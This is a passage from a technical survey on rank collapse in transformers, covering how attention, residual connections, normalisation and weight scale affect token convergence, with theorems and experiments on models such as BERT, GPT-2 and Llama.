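The term $R^\top q$, which all tokens now share, is a weighted average of the between-token part. It carries some information about individual tokens into the common part before the rest disappears. If *Paris* receives a large weight in $q$, the common part shifts towards the vector for *Paris*, so a probe may still detect a city somewhere in the prompt.

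The update to the common part is even simpler if the columns of $A$ also sum to one. Lapenna, Fioresi and Gharesifard (2026), in *Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis*, study attention that alternately rescales rows and columns until both sum to one. Every token then contributes equally to the new mean, so $R^\top q$ is replaced by the mean of the between-token part, which is zero. The common part becomes exactly $W^\top\bar{x}$, but the between-token part still shrinks at a cubic rate when scores are small.

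A probe for French that relies on the common part, with weights $w$, can therefore keep working after complete collapse. After one layer that turns $\bar{x}$ into $W^\top\bar{x}$, the weights $W^{-1}w$ give exactly the same scores if $W$ is invertible. A single head's matrix is not invertible, because it passes at most 64 of BERT-base's 768 dimensions, but the sum over 12 heads can be. Even then, many such matrices in a row may shrink the French direction so much relative to the others that it becomes hard to detect with a probe, a risk the theorem doesn't cover.

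Collapse also limits what later layers can add, because once the tokens are alike, attention has no distinct information to move between positions. If a property depends on word order, the network has to encode that information in the component all tokens share before they become alike. In the untrained networks that Masumura and Taki measured, it would have had only about three layers to do so.

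### Many heads as a sum of paths

With several heads per layer, every head reads the combined output of all the heads below it. Dong and colleagues separate these contributions by multiplying out the layers. Leaving out constant bias terms, the output of $L$ attention layers is

$$X^{(L)} = \sum_{h_1,\dots,h_L} \big(A_{h_L}\cdots A_{h_1}\big)\, X\, \big(W_{h_1}\cdots W_{h_L}\big).$$

Each term is a path through one head in every layer. The attention matrices on the left mix tokens, and the weight matrices on the right act on each token separately. The rows of each attention matrix sum to one, so the rows of their product do too, and each path is a weighted average over tokens followed by a linear map. The paths are not fully independent, since the attention weights in one layer depend on the outputs of all the heads in earlier layers.

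A network with 12 layers of 12 heads each has about 8.9 trillion paths. Adding layers does not prevent collapse in the range the theorem covers, because the number of paths grows exponentially with depth while the part of each path's output that differs between tokens shrinks doubly exponentially.

Feedforward blocks can't separate identical tokens, but they can slow collapse by magnifying small differences. If a block can enlarge a difference by at most a factor $\lambda$, the constant becomes $C = 4\beta H\lambda/\sqrt{d_h}$. When $\lambda$ is large enough, the bound no longer guarantees collapse, although this doesn't prove that the block prevents it. Dong and colleagues also argue that layer normalisation plays no role, which later work disputes.

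A residual connection lets a path bypass a layer. In a network with $L$ layers of $H$ heads each, $\binom{L}{l}H^l$ paths go through $l$ heads and bypass the other $L-l$ layers. A network with six layers of two heads, for example, has 729 paths. One of them bypasses every layer and carries the input unchanged, 12 go through a single head, and 64 go through a head in every layer. Dong and colleagues suggest that the short paths keep the token representations from converging.

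### Removing residual connections from trained models

To test the theory on real models, Dong and colleagues ran BERT and two related text models, ALBERT and XLNet, on 32 samples of 128 tokens from Wikipedia biographies. At every layer, they measured the size of the between-token part relative to the whole matrix, both before and after training. When they removed the residual connections, this ratio fell rapidly towards zero in all three models. Keeping the feedforward blocks did not seem to help.

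That last result is hard to interpret because, as Dong and colleagues point out, removing the connections from a trained model also gives its feedforward blocks inputs unlike any in their training. They expected slower collapse in a network retrained without the connections. Lapenna and colleagues repeated the test on a news classifier and two image classifiers, and the between-token part again began falling in the first layers. They too disabled the connections only after training, so their results have the same limitation.

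A smaller experiment in the 2021 paper avoids the problem by training a network without residual connections from the start. Dong and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to move two points along opposite arcs of a circle, one step at a time. They then fed its predictions back in as inputs, which is equivalent to stacking many copies of the layer. Without residual connections or a feedforward block, a network of width 32 brought the points together. At width 128, where the weights are larger by the theorem's measure, the convergence was hardly visible. Adding either component stopped or greatly slowed the convergence.

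Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *Force without transmission*, tested small decoder language models with 12 and 24 layers. They multiplied the input carried by each residual connection by a factor that they lowered from 1 to 0.02 over 1,500 training steps, so the other weights had time to adapt. In 18 of 20 runs, the networks entered a lasting collapse, in which the remaining differences between tokens lay mostly along one direction. In the first ten runs, the collapsed networks predicted text barely better than a model that uses only token frequencies. Collapse can therefore happen without a sudden change to the feedforward blocks' inputs.

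Yet the sudden change is itself harmful. Hofmann and Mäder also ran healthy networks, trained with full residual connections, with the factor set to 0.02. These networks had a prediction loss between 24 and 59, compared with about 7.6 for the networks that had adapted and collapsed. With a factor of 0.03 instead of 0.02, none of the 12-layer networks in the calibration runs collapsed. The trained weights could thus keep tokens apart with very little help from the residual connections, which the theorem would not suggest.

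The split into common and between-token parts explains why further training did not undo the collapse. When $R$ is zero, the output of a head is $\mathbf{1}\bar{x}^\top W$ whatever its attention weights are. Small changes to the query and key matrices then have no effect on the loss, so their gradient is zero and gradient descent does not change them. In 17 of the 18 collapsed networks, Hofmann and Mäder found almost no gradient on these matrices in any layer. Gradually restoring the residual connections made the tokens diverse again in all 18.

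Masumura and Taki trained image classifiers without residual connections at several depths. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, accuracy rose from 55% with one layer to 64% with two, then fell to 57% with four, 49% with eight and 10%, the level of chance, with 12. This resembles the rise and fall in graph networks, but collapse may not be the only cause of the fall. They also tested a variant of attention that carries a running average of the scores from layer to layer. In an untrained attention-only network with 12 layers, this variant kept the relative size of the between-token part at 0.40, far from collapse. Yet a trained 12-layer classifier that used it without residual connections still performed at chance. This suggests that training difficulties also contribute, though the evidence isn't conclusive because the two measurements come from different networks.

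### Accuracy of short and long paths

Dong and colleagues also tested how much paths of different lengths contribute in small transformers with residual connections. They used three tasks:

- **Memorisation:** learn a random binary label for each of the 128 tokens in 500 English sentences.
- **Sorting:** predict the alphabetical position of each letter in a sequence of eight.
- **Convex hull:** decide which of ten points in a plane are corners of the smallest convex shape that contains them all.

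"Attention Is Not All You Need" trained each network normally, then picked random sets of paths of the same length, summed their outputs and measured the accuracy of that sum alone. Paths through a single head reached accuracies above 0.8 on memorisation, 0.6 on sorting and 0.65 on the convex hull. Long paths did little better than guessing. The path that bypasses every layer contained no useful information, presumably because these tasks require a token to use information from other tokens.

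The pattern fits the theorem, since a long path gives nearly the same output for every token. But all three tasks require a separate label for each token, which depends on the differences between tokens that collapse removes. Long paths might do better at classifying a whole prompt, which the experiment did not test. The networks had also learned to use all their paths together, so a set of paths that fails on its own may still contribute to the full sum.

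### What the 2021 paper proves about residual connections

With a residual connection, the same argument gives a bound of the form

$$\|R'\| \le \|R\| + C\,\|R\|^3 .$$

The right-hand side is always at least $\|R\|$, so the bound no longer implies collapse. It doesn't rule out collapse either, because the differences can shrink to zero and still satisfy an upper bound.

For networks with residual connections, Dong and colleagues prove only a modest result. For infinitely many settings of the weights, the between-token part is at least as large at the last layer as at the input, however deep the network is. Their simplest example sets every value matrix to zero, so attention adds nothing and the residual connections carry the input unchanged to the last layer. This shows that collapse is avoidable, but such a network computes nothing. They left a tight lower bound for more realistic weights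 as an open problem.

Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, accepts the theorem for pure attention and argues that residual connections prevent collapse for almost all inputs. But his argument concerns exact matrix rank, and a matrix can have full rank even when its rows are almost identical.

The two-token example shows why no general guarantee is possible. With a residual connection, the value $a$ becomes $a + a\tanh(a^2)$, so the tokens move apart. Changing the value weight from 1 to −1 gives $a - a\tanh(a^2)$, and the tokens approach each other, though much more slowly than without the connection. If $a$ starts at 0.5, the tokens are still at about 0.07 and −0.07 after 100 layers.

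## One attention layer with a residual connection: when tokens still converge

In the two-token example at the end of the previous section, whether the tokens moved apart or together depended on the sign of one value weight. Dovonon and colleagues derive a similar but more general rule. They apply one attention layer with a residual connection many times, using the same attention weights and matrices each time. Whether the tokens converge then depends on the eigenvalues of two matrices.

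### How each pattern grows

With $W = W_V W_O$ as before, the layer is

$$X^{(l+1)} = X^{(l)} + A X^{(l)} W .$$

Let $v$ be an eigenvector of the attention matrix, so that $Av = \mu v$, and let $u$ be a vector with $u^\top W = \omega u^\top$. The entries of $v$ form a pattern across tokens, and $u$ is a direction in the space of token vectors. In the matrix $v u^\top$, each token holds a multiple of $u$, and $v$ lists the multiples. One layer turns this matrix into

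$$v u^\top + A v u^\top W = (1 + \mu\omega)\, v u^\top .$$

Each layer multiplies such a combination, or mode, by the factor $1+\mu\omega$ without changing its shape. If $A$ and $W$ can both be diagonalised, any matrix of token vectors is a sum of modes. After enough layers, the mode whose factor has the largest absolute value is much larger than the rest.

The rows of $A$ sum to one, so the pattern that gives every token the same number has eigenvalue $\mu = 1$. If all attention weights are positive, every other eigenvalue is smaller in absolute value, so only modes with $|\mu| < 1$ can carry differences between tokens.

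If the largest factor belongs to a mode with $\mu = 1$, all tokens approach the same vector, at least relative to their size. If it belongs to a single mode with another $\mu$, the matrix approaches rank one but the tokens stay distinct. They approach different multiples of one vector, some with opposite signs.

The matrix can avoid rank one only if several modes tie for the largest factor and differ in both their token pattern and their direction. For example, the three-token averaging matrix from the first section has eigenvalues 1, ¼ and ¼. If $W$ is −0.5 times the identity matrix, each layer multiplies the common part by 0.5 and both patterns of differences by 0.875. Neither pattern outgrows the other, so the matrix can keep rank two. But training is unlikely to produce such exact ties, so in practice this model leads to rank one, whether or not the tokens become identical.

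Without the residual connection, the factors are $\mu\omega$, and the largest in magnitude always has $\mu = 1$. Tokens therefore always become identical, but only exponentially fast, because fixed attention weights can't become more alike from layer to layer as they do in the 2021 theorem.

With the residual connection, the common part dominates if all the value eigenvalues $\omega$ are positive, and a pattern of differences dominates if they all lie between −1 and 0. Dovonon and colleagues state these two cases as a corollary, but in practice, value matrices have eigenvalues of both signs. If the attention eigenvalues are all positive, a single positive $\omega$ is enough for the common part to dominate eventually, because it gives a factor above 1, while negative $\omega$ of moderate size give factors below 1.

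The proof also includes the false claim that the eigenvalues of $A$ are always real. If three tokens are arranged in a circle and each gives 80% of its weight to the next token and 10% each to itself and the remaining token, two of the eigenvalues are complex. The calculation of the modes still holds, but the list of modes that can dominate needs more care. The assumption that all weights are positive also excludes the masked attention used in decoders.

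### Two tokens over ten layers

Take two tokens, $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$. Their common part is $(10, 0)$, and they differ from it by 1 in the second coordinate. Each token gives 60% of its attention to itself and 40% to the other, so the eigenvalues of $A$ are 1 and 0.2. Let $W$ be $\omega$ times the identity. With a residual connection, each layer multiplies the common part by 1.5 and the difference by 1.1 when $\omega = 0.5$, and by 0.5 and 0.9 respectively when $\omega = -0.5$.

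| After ten layers | Common part | Difference from it | Relative difference (start = 1) | Mean cosine | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 1.36 |
| No residual connection, ω = 0.5 | 0.0098 | 0.0000000001 | 0.0000001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Residual connection, ω = 0.5 | 577 | 2.59 | 0.045 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Residual connection, ω = −0.5 | 0.0098 | 0.35 | 357 | −1.00 | 1.13 |

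Without the residual connection, the difference between the two tokens relative to their common part falls to about one ten-millionth of its original size. With the residual connection and $\omega = 0.5$, the relative difference falls to 0.045, but the difference itself grows 2.6-fold. With $\omega = -0.5$, the difference shrinks to about a third of its original size but grows 357-fold relative to the common part, because the latter has almost vanished. The two tokens then point in nearly opposite directions, and the effective rank is still close to one.

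In the third row, a linear probe that reads the second coordinate, with its threshold at zero, separates the two tokens by a margin of 2.6, up from 1 at the start, even though the row looks like collapse by every relative measure. The large common part doesn't affect the probe because it is zero in that coordinate.

The common part can make a probe fail when it varies between prompts. Suppose its second coordinate is 0.5 in one prompt and −0.5 in another. At the start, a threshold at zero separates the first token from the second in both prompts. After ten layers, the common parts are at about 29 and −29 in that coordinate, and the tokens are only 2.6 to either side of them. No single threshold then works for both prompts, although subtracting each prompt's mean before applying the probe would restore the separation. In a space with thousands of coordinates, a probe may also find a direction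 in which the token differences remain and the common parts vary less between prompts.

The relative size of the difference also matters because of normalisation. If we divide each token by its length, the difference drops from 0.1 to 0.0045. A probe on the rescaled vectors then needs weights about 22 times larger to produce the same scores, and regularisation discourages large weights. In a Pre-Norm model, the attention and feedforward blocks also take normalised vectors as input, so the difference may be harder for later layers to use even when it is no harder for a probe on the raw stream to use.

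Growth of the common part doesn't make a property of the whole prompt harder to detect with an averaging probe, because the probe uses the common part. The calculation also covers steering that adds the same vector to every token, because that vector lies entirely in modes with $\mu = 1$. With $\omega = 0.5$, the added vector is 58 times as large ten layers later, and with $\omega = -0.5$ it is a thousandth of its original size. So in this model, the positive eigenvalues that make tokens converge also amplify the steering vector.

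### Smoothing in trained models

Dovonon and colleagues measured the relative size of the between-token part, the mean cosine and the effective rank through the layers of six trained models. Four were image classifiers trained on ImageNet's more than a million photographs. In these four, the measures moved towards collapse with depth, although effective rank stayed fairly high in the 12-layer models and fell further only in deeper ones. A small classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny images in 100 classes, had less smoothing at later layers by all three measures. The only language model was Crammed BERT, a version of BERT trained in a day on one graphics card. Its measures oscillated between more and less smoothing.

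The smoothing came from attention in some models but not in others. Attention lowered the relative size of the between-token part by about 1.0 in two of the ImageNet models and left this ratio almost unchanged in another. In Crammed BERT, attention raised the ratio by 0.99 and layer normalisation lowered it by 0.92, which is the opposite of what an account based on averaging would predict.

The eigenvalues of the trained value matrices don't explain the pattern by themselves either. They were spread evenly around zero in the language models and leaned negative in the vision models. Leaning negative should favour differences between tokens, yet the ImageNet models smoothed. The theorem concerns one layer repeated forever, but these models have different weights at each layer, and 12 or 24 layers may be too few for the largest factor to dominate.

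Controlling the signs of the eigenvalues during training is a better test of the theory. Dovonon and colleagues rewrote the value matrices so that they could restrict the eigenvalues to the range from −1 to 0 or from 0 to 1, then trained models of each kind. On CIFAR-100, the results matched the prediction on all three measures. On ImageNet, the restriction had little effect on the ratio or the cosine and a moderate effect on effective rank in later layers. In Crammed BERT, negative eigenvalues reduced smoothing only on the cosine measure, and positive eigenvalues increased it only on the ratio and effective rank.

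Layer normalisation may explain part of this weak control. In a Pre-Norm model, its learned scale changes the input to attention but not the residual connection, so a negative scale acts like a change of sign in $W$. When Dovonon and colleagues gave layers negative scales and applied each one 128 times to an image, the layers meant to smooth the image sharpened it, and vice versa. With Post-Norm, which rescales the sum of the attention output and the residual, the layers behaved as the theory predicts, though the sharpening ones tended to be unstable.

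### Random weights at the start of training

Before training, value weights have no preferred sign. Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022), in *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, show that in this case residual connections slow the convergence of tokens but don't stop it. They assume that every token attends equally to all tokens, and prove this for randomly initialised heads in the limit of infinite width. They also leave out layer normalisation and make the feedforward block linear. Each layer has its own random weights with mean zero, and the network multiplies each attention block's output by a strength $s$ before adding it to the residual stream.

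Uniform attention has one eigenvalue of 1, and all the others are 0. An attention block therefore adds something only to the common part. Because the new weights are random, the addition is as likely to point with the existing common part as against it, and on average the squared lengths add up. The squared size of the common part grows by $1+s^2$ per layer, while attention leaves the between-token part as it was. Feedforward blocks enlarge both parts equally. Combining the two growth formulas that Noci and colleagues derive gives

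$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|R_L\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{1}\bar{x}_L^\top\|^2} = \frac{1}{(1+s^2)^{L}}\;\frac{\|R_0\|^2}{\|\mathbf{1}\bar{x}_0^\top\|^2}.$$

At full strength, $s = 1$, the squared ratio halves at every layer. In the limit of infinite depth the correlation between tokens reaches one. For $n$ tokens that start with equal lengths and at right angles to each other, the average correlation after $L$ layers is

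$$\rho_L = \frac{2^L - 1}{2^L - 1 + n} .$$

With 128 tokens, this gives a correlation of 0.33 after six layers and 0.97 after 12. Weakening each block as the network gets deeper prevents this. With $s = 1/\sqrt{L}$, the total growth $(1+1/L)^L$ stays below $e \approx 2.72$, and the correlation stays at about 0.01 however deep the network is.

High correlation between tokens also makes the network hard to train. Under further simplifying assumptions, Noci and colleagues find that the squared gradient of an attention block's output is proportional to $(1-\rho)^2$ for the query weights and to $1+\rho(n-1)$ for the value weights. Compared with uncorrelated tokens, a correlation of 0.97 makes the squared gradient about a thousand times smaller for the query weights and 124 times larger for the value weights. The collapsed networks of the previous section are the extreme case, in which the query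 and key gradients vanish completely.

In a German-to-English translation test, a Post-Norm model with six encoder and six decoder layers scored 31.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, when trained with plain gradient descent. Removing normalisation and weakening the blocks raised the score to 32.8. Adding a factor inside the softmax to strengthen the query and key gradients raised it to 35.7. The Post-Norm model scored 35.4 when trained with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight. Most of the improvement under plain gradient descent therefore came from correcting the gradients rather than from keeping the tokens apart.

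Other work on random weights modifies this result but doesn't overturn it. *Mind the Gap* (2024) drops the assumption of uniform attention and finds a gap between the two largest eigenvalues of a random attention matrix, which speeds up collapse with depth. It proposes removing the direction of the largest eigenvalue from every attention matrix so that attention no longer enlarges the common part. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) reports that the correlation settles below one with dropout, which sets random entries to zero during training. But dropout keeps tokens apart by adding separate noise to each, so a lower correlation doesn't mean more information about the tokens has survived.

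Noci and colleagues also found that Pre-Norm slows the rise in correlation between tokens when block outputs are not scaled down. As the residual stream grows in a Pre-Norm model, each block adds less relative to the stream's size.

Their results describe networks before training. Training can separate tokens that start out aligned, although Noci and colleagues found that this becomes harder as networks get deeper. The correlation between tokens at initialisation is therefore weak evidence about the trained models that researchers probe.

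### Stronger residual connections and smaller weights

Instead of weakening the blocks, a designer can strengthen the residual connection. *Lambda-Skip Connections* multiplies the input that the connection carries by a number $\lambda$, so that a layer computes $\lambda X + AXW$ and then rescales every token to length one. Ignoring the rescaling, the eigenvalue argument still applies. In the two-token example with $\omega = 0.5$, each layer multiplies the relative difference by

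$$\frac{\lambda + 0.1}{\lambda + 0.5} .$$

This factor is 0.73 for the usual $\lambda = 1$ and 0.93 for $\lambda = 5$, so after ten layers the relative difference is 0.045 and 0.47, respectively. For $\lambda = -1$ the factor is 1.8, because reversing the residual connection has the same effect on the ratio as reversing the sign of $W$. This may explain why negative values of $\lambda$ left the tokens more distinct than positive ones in tests on the trained text model ALBERT and on Mamba-2, which mixes tokens with a recurrence instead of attention. The paper explains this result only loosely, by analogy with negative feedback. Values near zero led to collapse in both models.

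The paper's main theorem is a lower bound for networks of finite depth. For a chosen rate $a$ below 1, it guarantees that the squared size of the between-token part keeps at least a share $a$ at every layer, provided that the tokens differ enough at the start and that

$$|\lambda| > \frac{a+\sqrt{a}}{1-a}\; S\,C .$$

Here $S$ is the largest norm of any value matrix, and $C$ is the largest norm of any attention matrix, for which the paper uses the upper limit $\sqrt{n}$. This is a guarantee, unlike the upper bounds in the 2021 paper, but its conditions are strict. For 128 tokens and value matrices of width 768 initialized at their usual scale, $SC$ is about 314. $\lambda$ must then exceed 750 even to guarantee that the squared difference shrinks by no more than half at each layer. At such values, attention contributes almost nothing, and the network comes close to the example with zero value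 weights that Dong and colleagues used. The paper describes its condition as too conservative and reports that much smaller values prevented collapse in its tests.

It also gives a two-token example in which collapse happens despite a residual connection. The model is a simplified relative of Mamba-2, and with $\lambda = 1$ the tangent of the angle between the tokens shrinks by a third at every layer.

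Cirrincione cites a preprint arguing that large weights, not residual connections, prevent the damage from rank collapse. Its theorem applies to attention layers with residual connections when the numbers of layers and heads are fixed. If no weight exceeds a small number $\eta$, a single-layer network can approximate the whole stack's output with an error proportional to $\eta$. The preprint calls this layer collapse.

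The theorem is less surprising than it sounds because small value weights make every block add little, so the output of the whole stack is already within such an error of its input. A single layer that adds nothing would satisfy the bound. Layer collapse therefore means the attention layers do very little, and the tokens may remain as different as they started. In the two-token example with $\omega = 0.01$, the relative difference falls by only 8% over ten layers. Over 1,000 layers it would fall to 0.0004 of its original size, so small weights slow convergence but don't prevent it.

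Large weights don't guarantee distinct tokens either. In the example, raising $\omega$ from 0.5 to 5 makes the tokens converge faster, with the relative difference falling by two thirds per layer. Large query and key weights can slow convergence if they make each token attend mostly to itself. If each token gives itself 99% of its attention, the second eigenvalue of $A$ is 0.98, and with $\omega = 0.5$ the relative difference falls by only 6% over ten layers.

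*Force without transmission* (2026) also tested networks whose residual connections stayed at full strength. Neither gradually increasing weight decay, which shrinks weights, nor starting from larger weights made these networks collapse. A burst of very fast learning did lower their rank. The networks had only 9 to 11 million parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

Transformers can keep tokens apart at the start of training without residual connections. *Cutting the Skip* (2025) describes an earlier method that trained transformers this way by altering attention so that the matrix of similarities between tokens did not approach rank one.

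### Exact rank and near-collapse

Cirrincione claims that residual connections prevent collapse for almost all inputs, which appears to contradict Noci and colleagues. According to his theorem, an attention layer with a residual connection increases the rank of almost every input whose rank is below the maximum.

The theorem has a gap because "almost every" allows exceptions with zero volume in the space of all matrices, and the matrices below maximum rank have zero volume. It would hold even if the layer never increased the rank of any of them. Identical tokens are an exception, since they stay identical after every layer. A version for inputs drawn at random from the matrices of a given rank seems plausible for typical weights.

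Even a repaired version would not rule out the convergence that Noci and colleagues describe. In the two-token example with $\omega = 0.5$, the exact rank is 2 at every depth, while the effective rank falls from 1.36 to 1.03 in ten layers and continues towards 1. *Lambda-Skip Connections* also notes that the output matrix has full rank with probability one after any finite number of layers, so it measures the size of the between-token part instead of the exact rank.

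Cirrincione proves that, under mild conditions, layer normalisation leaves the exact rank of the differences between tokens unchanged. But in the ImageNet models that Dovonon and colleagues measured, it raised the effective rank by 10 to 19.

### Different assumptions, compatible theorems

| Result | Weights | Attention | What it tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dovonon and colleagues | The same at every layer | Fixed and positive | Ratio, cosine and rank at infinite depth |
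| Noci and colleagues | Random, new at every layer | Uniform | Average correlation between tokens |
| *Lambda-Skip Connections* | Any of limited size | Computed from the input | Size of the between-token part at finite depth |
| Small-weights preprint | All close to zero | Computed from the input | Distance from the output of a one-layer network |
| Cirrincione | Typical values | Computed from the input | Exact rank after one layer |

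The theorem of Dovonon and colleagues agrees with earlier theory where the two overlap, although they present it as largely contradicting that theory and suggest that the assumption of uniform attention may be one reason. If we repeat a single layer with uniform attention and random value weights, the modes that carry differences between tokens have a factor of exactly 1. A large random matrix almost certainly has some eigenvalue with a positive real part, which gives the part the tokens share a factor above 1. The tokens therefore converge under Dovonon and colleagues' assumptions too.

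Tokens can avoid convergence in the fixed-layer model only if the value matrices have suitable eigenvalues, such as mostly negative ones. Random initialisation doesn't provide these. Training might produce them, but the measured eigenvalues include many of both signs.

The disagreement is mostly about what "prevent" means. A residual connection can prevent tokens from becoming identical at any finite depth, even as they grow more alike at every layer. How alike they become over a few dozen layers depends on how large each block's output is relative to the residual stream, and on whether that output reinforces or cancels what the tokens already share.

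## How residual connections shorten the paths information takes

The branch-to-skip ratio compares how much a block adds to the residual stream with how much the residual connection carries past it. *Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) uses this ratio to explain how much of the input still affects the output of a deep network. Everett's networks contain only feedforward blocks, so they don't average over tokens. They can still lose rank with depth, because blocks pass on some directions of a vector much more strongly than others.

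### Multiplying out the blocks

The input–output Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the final vector $h_L$ with respect to the initial vector $h_0$. It describes how a small change to the input in any direction changes the output. When its effective rank is low, input changes in only a few directions have much effect on the output.

A block with a residual connection computes $h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \beta f_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the block and is usually 1. If $J_\ell$ is the Jacobian of $f_\ell$, the whole network has the Jacobian

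$$\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_0} = (I+\beta J_L)\cdots(I+\beta J_1) = \sum_{k=0}^{L}\beta^k S_k, \qquad S_k = \sum_{\ell_1<\dots<\ell_k} J_{\ell_k}\cdots J_{\ell_1}.$$

Each term is a path that goes through $k$ blocks and bypasses the rest. With 48 blocks there are about 280 trillion paths, of which 17,296 go through exactly three blocks. Dong and colleagues used a similar expansion over attention heads when they tested short and long paths separately.

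Long paths lose rank because each block stretches some directions more than others, and the difference compounds. Suppose every block multiplies one direction by 1 and a second by 0.5. A single block has an effective rank of 1.89, but ten in a row have an effective rank of 1.01. A residual connection adds each block's input to its output, so the factors become 2 and 1.5, and the effective rank after ten blocks is 1.23. If the block's output is first scaled by $\beta = 0.1$, the factors become 1.1 and 1.05, and the effective rank after ten blocks is 1.95. When Everett placed a residual connection around every fourth block of an untrained network, rank fell through the blocks and rose again at each connection.

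The branch-to-skip ratio of block $\ell$ is

$$r_\ell = \frac{\|\beta J_\ell\|_F}{\|I\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A high ratio gives long paths more weight, so the Jacobian loses rank. A low ratio preserves rank, but the network then behaves like an ensemble of shallow networks. Every block reads nearly the same input and adds its own correction, and block 30 makes little use of what block 10 computed.

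### How many blocks a typical path goes through

A rough count is possible if the blocks' Jacobians are independent and random, as they nearly are before training. Different paths then point in unrelated directions, so their squared norms add. Bypassing block $\ell$ contributes a factor of 1 to a path's squared norm, and going through it contributes $r_\ell^2$. Weighted by squared norm, the average number of blocks on a path is therefore

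$$\bar{k} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{r_\ell^2}{1+r_\ell^2}.$$

With 48 blocks and a ratio of $1/\sqrt{48}$, this gives $48/49$, or about one block per path. If the squared ratio is one half at every block, it gives 16 blocks per path.

The second case describes an untrained Post-Norm network with ReLU and standard starting weights. Post-Norm resets the stream to the same length after each block, so the ratio never changes. In a Pre-Norm network, the stream grows while the blocks' outputs keep roughly the same length. Everett derives that the stream's squared length after $\ell$ blocks is $1+\ell/2$ times its starting value. The squared ratio at block $\ell$ is therefore $1/(\ell+1)$, which falls from $1/2$ at the first block to $1/49$ at the last of 48. The formula gives an average of three blocks per path. In Everett's measurements of untrained 48-block Pre-Norm networks, the paths through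 three blocks also had the largest combined norm.

| Blocks in the network | Ratio of 1/√L at every block | Pre-Norm | Post-Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 4 |
| 48 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 16 |
| 192 | 1.0 | 4.3 | 64 |

Average path length grows in proportion to depth under Post-Norm but only logarithmically under Pre-Norm. This is why the rank of the Jacobian collapses in deep Post-Norm networks and levels off in Pre-Norm ones. Later Pre-Norm blocks change the residual stream so little that they barely reduce the rank.

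Everett also tested whether the rank collapses because normalisation removes directions from the Jacobian. Normalisation makes the output insensitive to changes in a vector's length, so each normalisation step removes one direction. Every path goes through this step in Post-Norm, while the residual connection bypasses it in Pre-Norm. Everett altered the derivative so that normalisation still rescaled the stream but no longer removed a direction, and the rank collapsed as before, with a difference of at most 0.4% of full rank. Networks without normalisation also lost rank at the same rate as Post-Norm, because their ratio stays constant too.

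Across depths, the effective rank depended on $\sqrt{L}$ times the ratio at unit stream length. Setting $\beta = 1/\sqrt{L}$ therefore keeps the rank the same at any depth. Noci and colleagues used the same scaling to stop tokens from becoming alike.

### Rank at the start and success in training

Everett tested whether low rank matters by training networks of up to 384 blocks on CIFAR-10. Pre-Norm networks trained at every depth. With standard starting weights, Post-Norm networks trained at up to 96 blocks, but reached only 18% accuracy at 192 blocks and 10%, which is chance, at 384. Halving the starting weights kept their accuracy at 50% or above at every depth. The networks that failed had Jacobians whose rank had collapsed at initialization.

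But rank may not be the only cause. The highest learning rate at which the standard Post-Norm networks trained fell from about 0.003 at 12 blocks to 0.0001 at 96, and the lowest rate Everett tried was 0.00003. Some of the deeper networks might have trained at smaller rates.

A second experiment shows that another kind of low rank can be harmless. If a feedforward block has only one weight matrix followed by ReLU, its outputs are never negative, so every block adds a similar positive mean to the residual stream. These means accumulate until the vectors for all inputs point in nearly the same direction. A standard feedforward block has a second matrix after the ReLU, which prevents this by turning each block's mean in a different direction. Yet with Pre-Norm, Everett's one-matrix and two-matrix networks reached CIFAR-10 accuracies within a percentage point of each other at depths of up to 1,000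 blocks, even though the vectors in the one-matrix networks started with an effective rank of about two.

CIFAR-10 is also easy enough that shallow networks do about as well as deep ones, so it tests whether a network trains at all, not whether it benefits from depth. Everett's theory leaves out attention and describes untrained networks, so its relevance to language models depends on whether the ratio still declines after training.

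### How trained language models use their depth

Everett checked this in the feedforward blocks of GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium. Before training, the blocks' Jacobians were uncorrelated, as the count assumes. After training, they were weakly positively correlated, and their sum was larger than independence would predict, by a factor of 1.8 in Small and 2.2 in Medium. Positive correlations give longer paths more weight than the formula does. But the residual stream also grew faster than before training, mostly in the final blocks, and this faster growth lowers the ratio further.

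Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied much larger Pre-Norm models. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten school maths problems and measured the length of each layer's output relative to the residual stream. The layers in the second half added much less than those in the first.

They then skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the outputs of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on later layers, although it still mattered for next-token prediction. Skipping one of these layers only at earlier tokens had almost no effect on predictions for later tokens. Late layers therefore seem to make largely separate corrections to the current prediction, much like the members of an ensemble.

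The change is in the direction Everett's theory predicts, but it doesn't follow the predicted $1/\sqrt{\ell}$ curve, which falls steeply in the first few layers and then flattens. In Llama the contributions stayed fairly steady through the first half, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again in the last few layers. In Qwen 3 the later contributions declined less, and in the 32-billion-parameter version the early layers mattered less than the late ones. All these models use Pre-Norm, so its effect on stream growth can't explain the differences between them. Training can also enlarge the weights of later layers to compensate for a growing stream, although Csordás and his co-authors note that weight decay discourages this.

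Comparisons between models also show smaller steps in deeper ones. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, report that the average length of a layer's update, relative to the stream, was 0.54 in a 12-layer model and 0.18 in an unrelated 64-layer one. That is a threefold drop, while the $1/\sqrt{\ell}$ rule predicts roughly a twofold one. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, measured the angle by which each layer turns a token's vector in the Pythia family of language models. In the middle layers, the average angle shrank approximately in inverse proportion to the number of layers, which is also faster than the rule predicts.

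Liu and colleagues interpret this as ensemble behaviour. They also fitted a formula to about 200 training results and found that the part of the prediction loss due to limited depth falls roughly as one over the number of layers, which is what averaging over many similar layers would produce. The fitted exponent is uncertain, at 1.2 ± 0.3, and other mechanisms can give the same power law.

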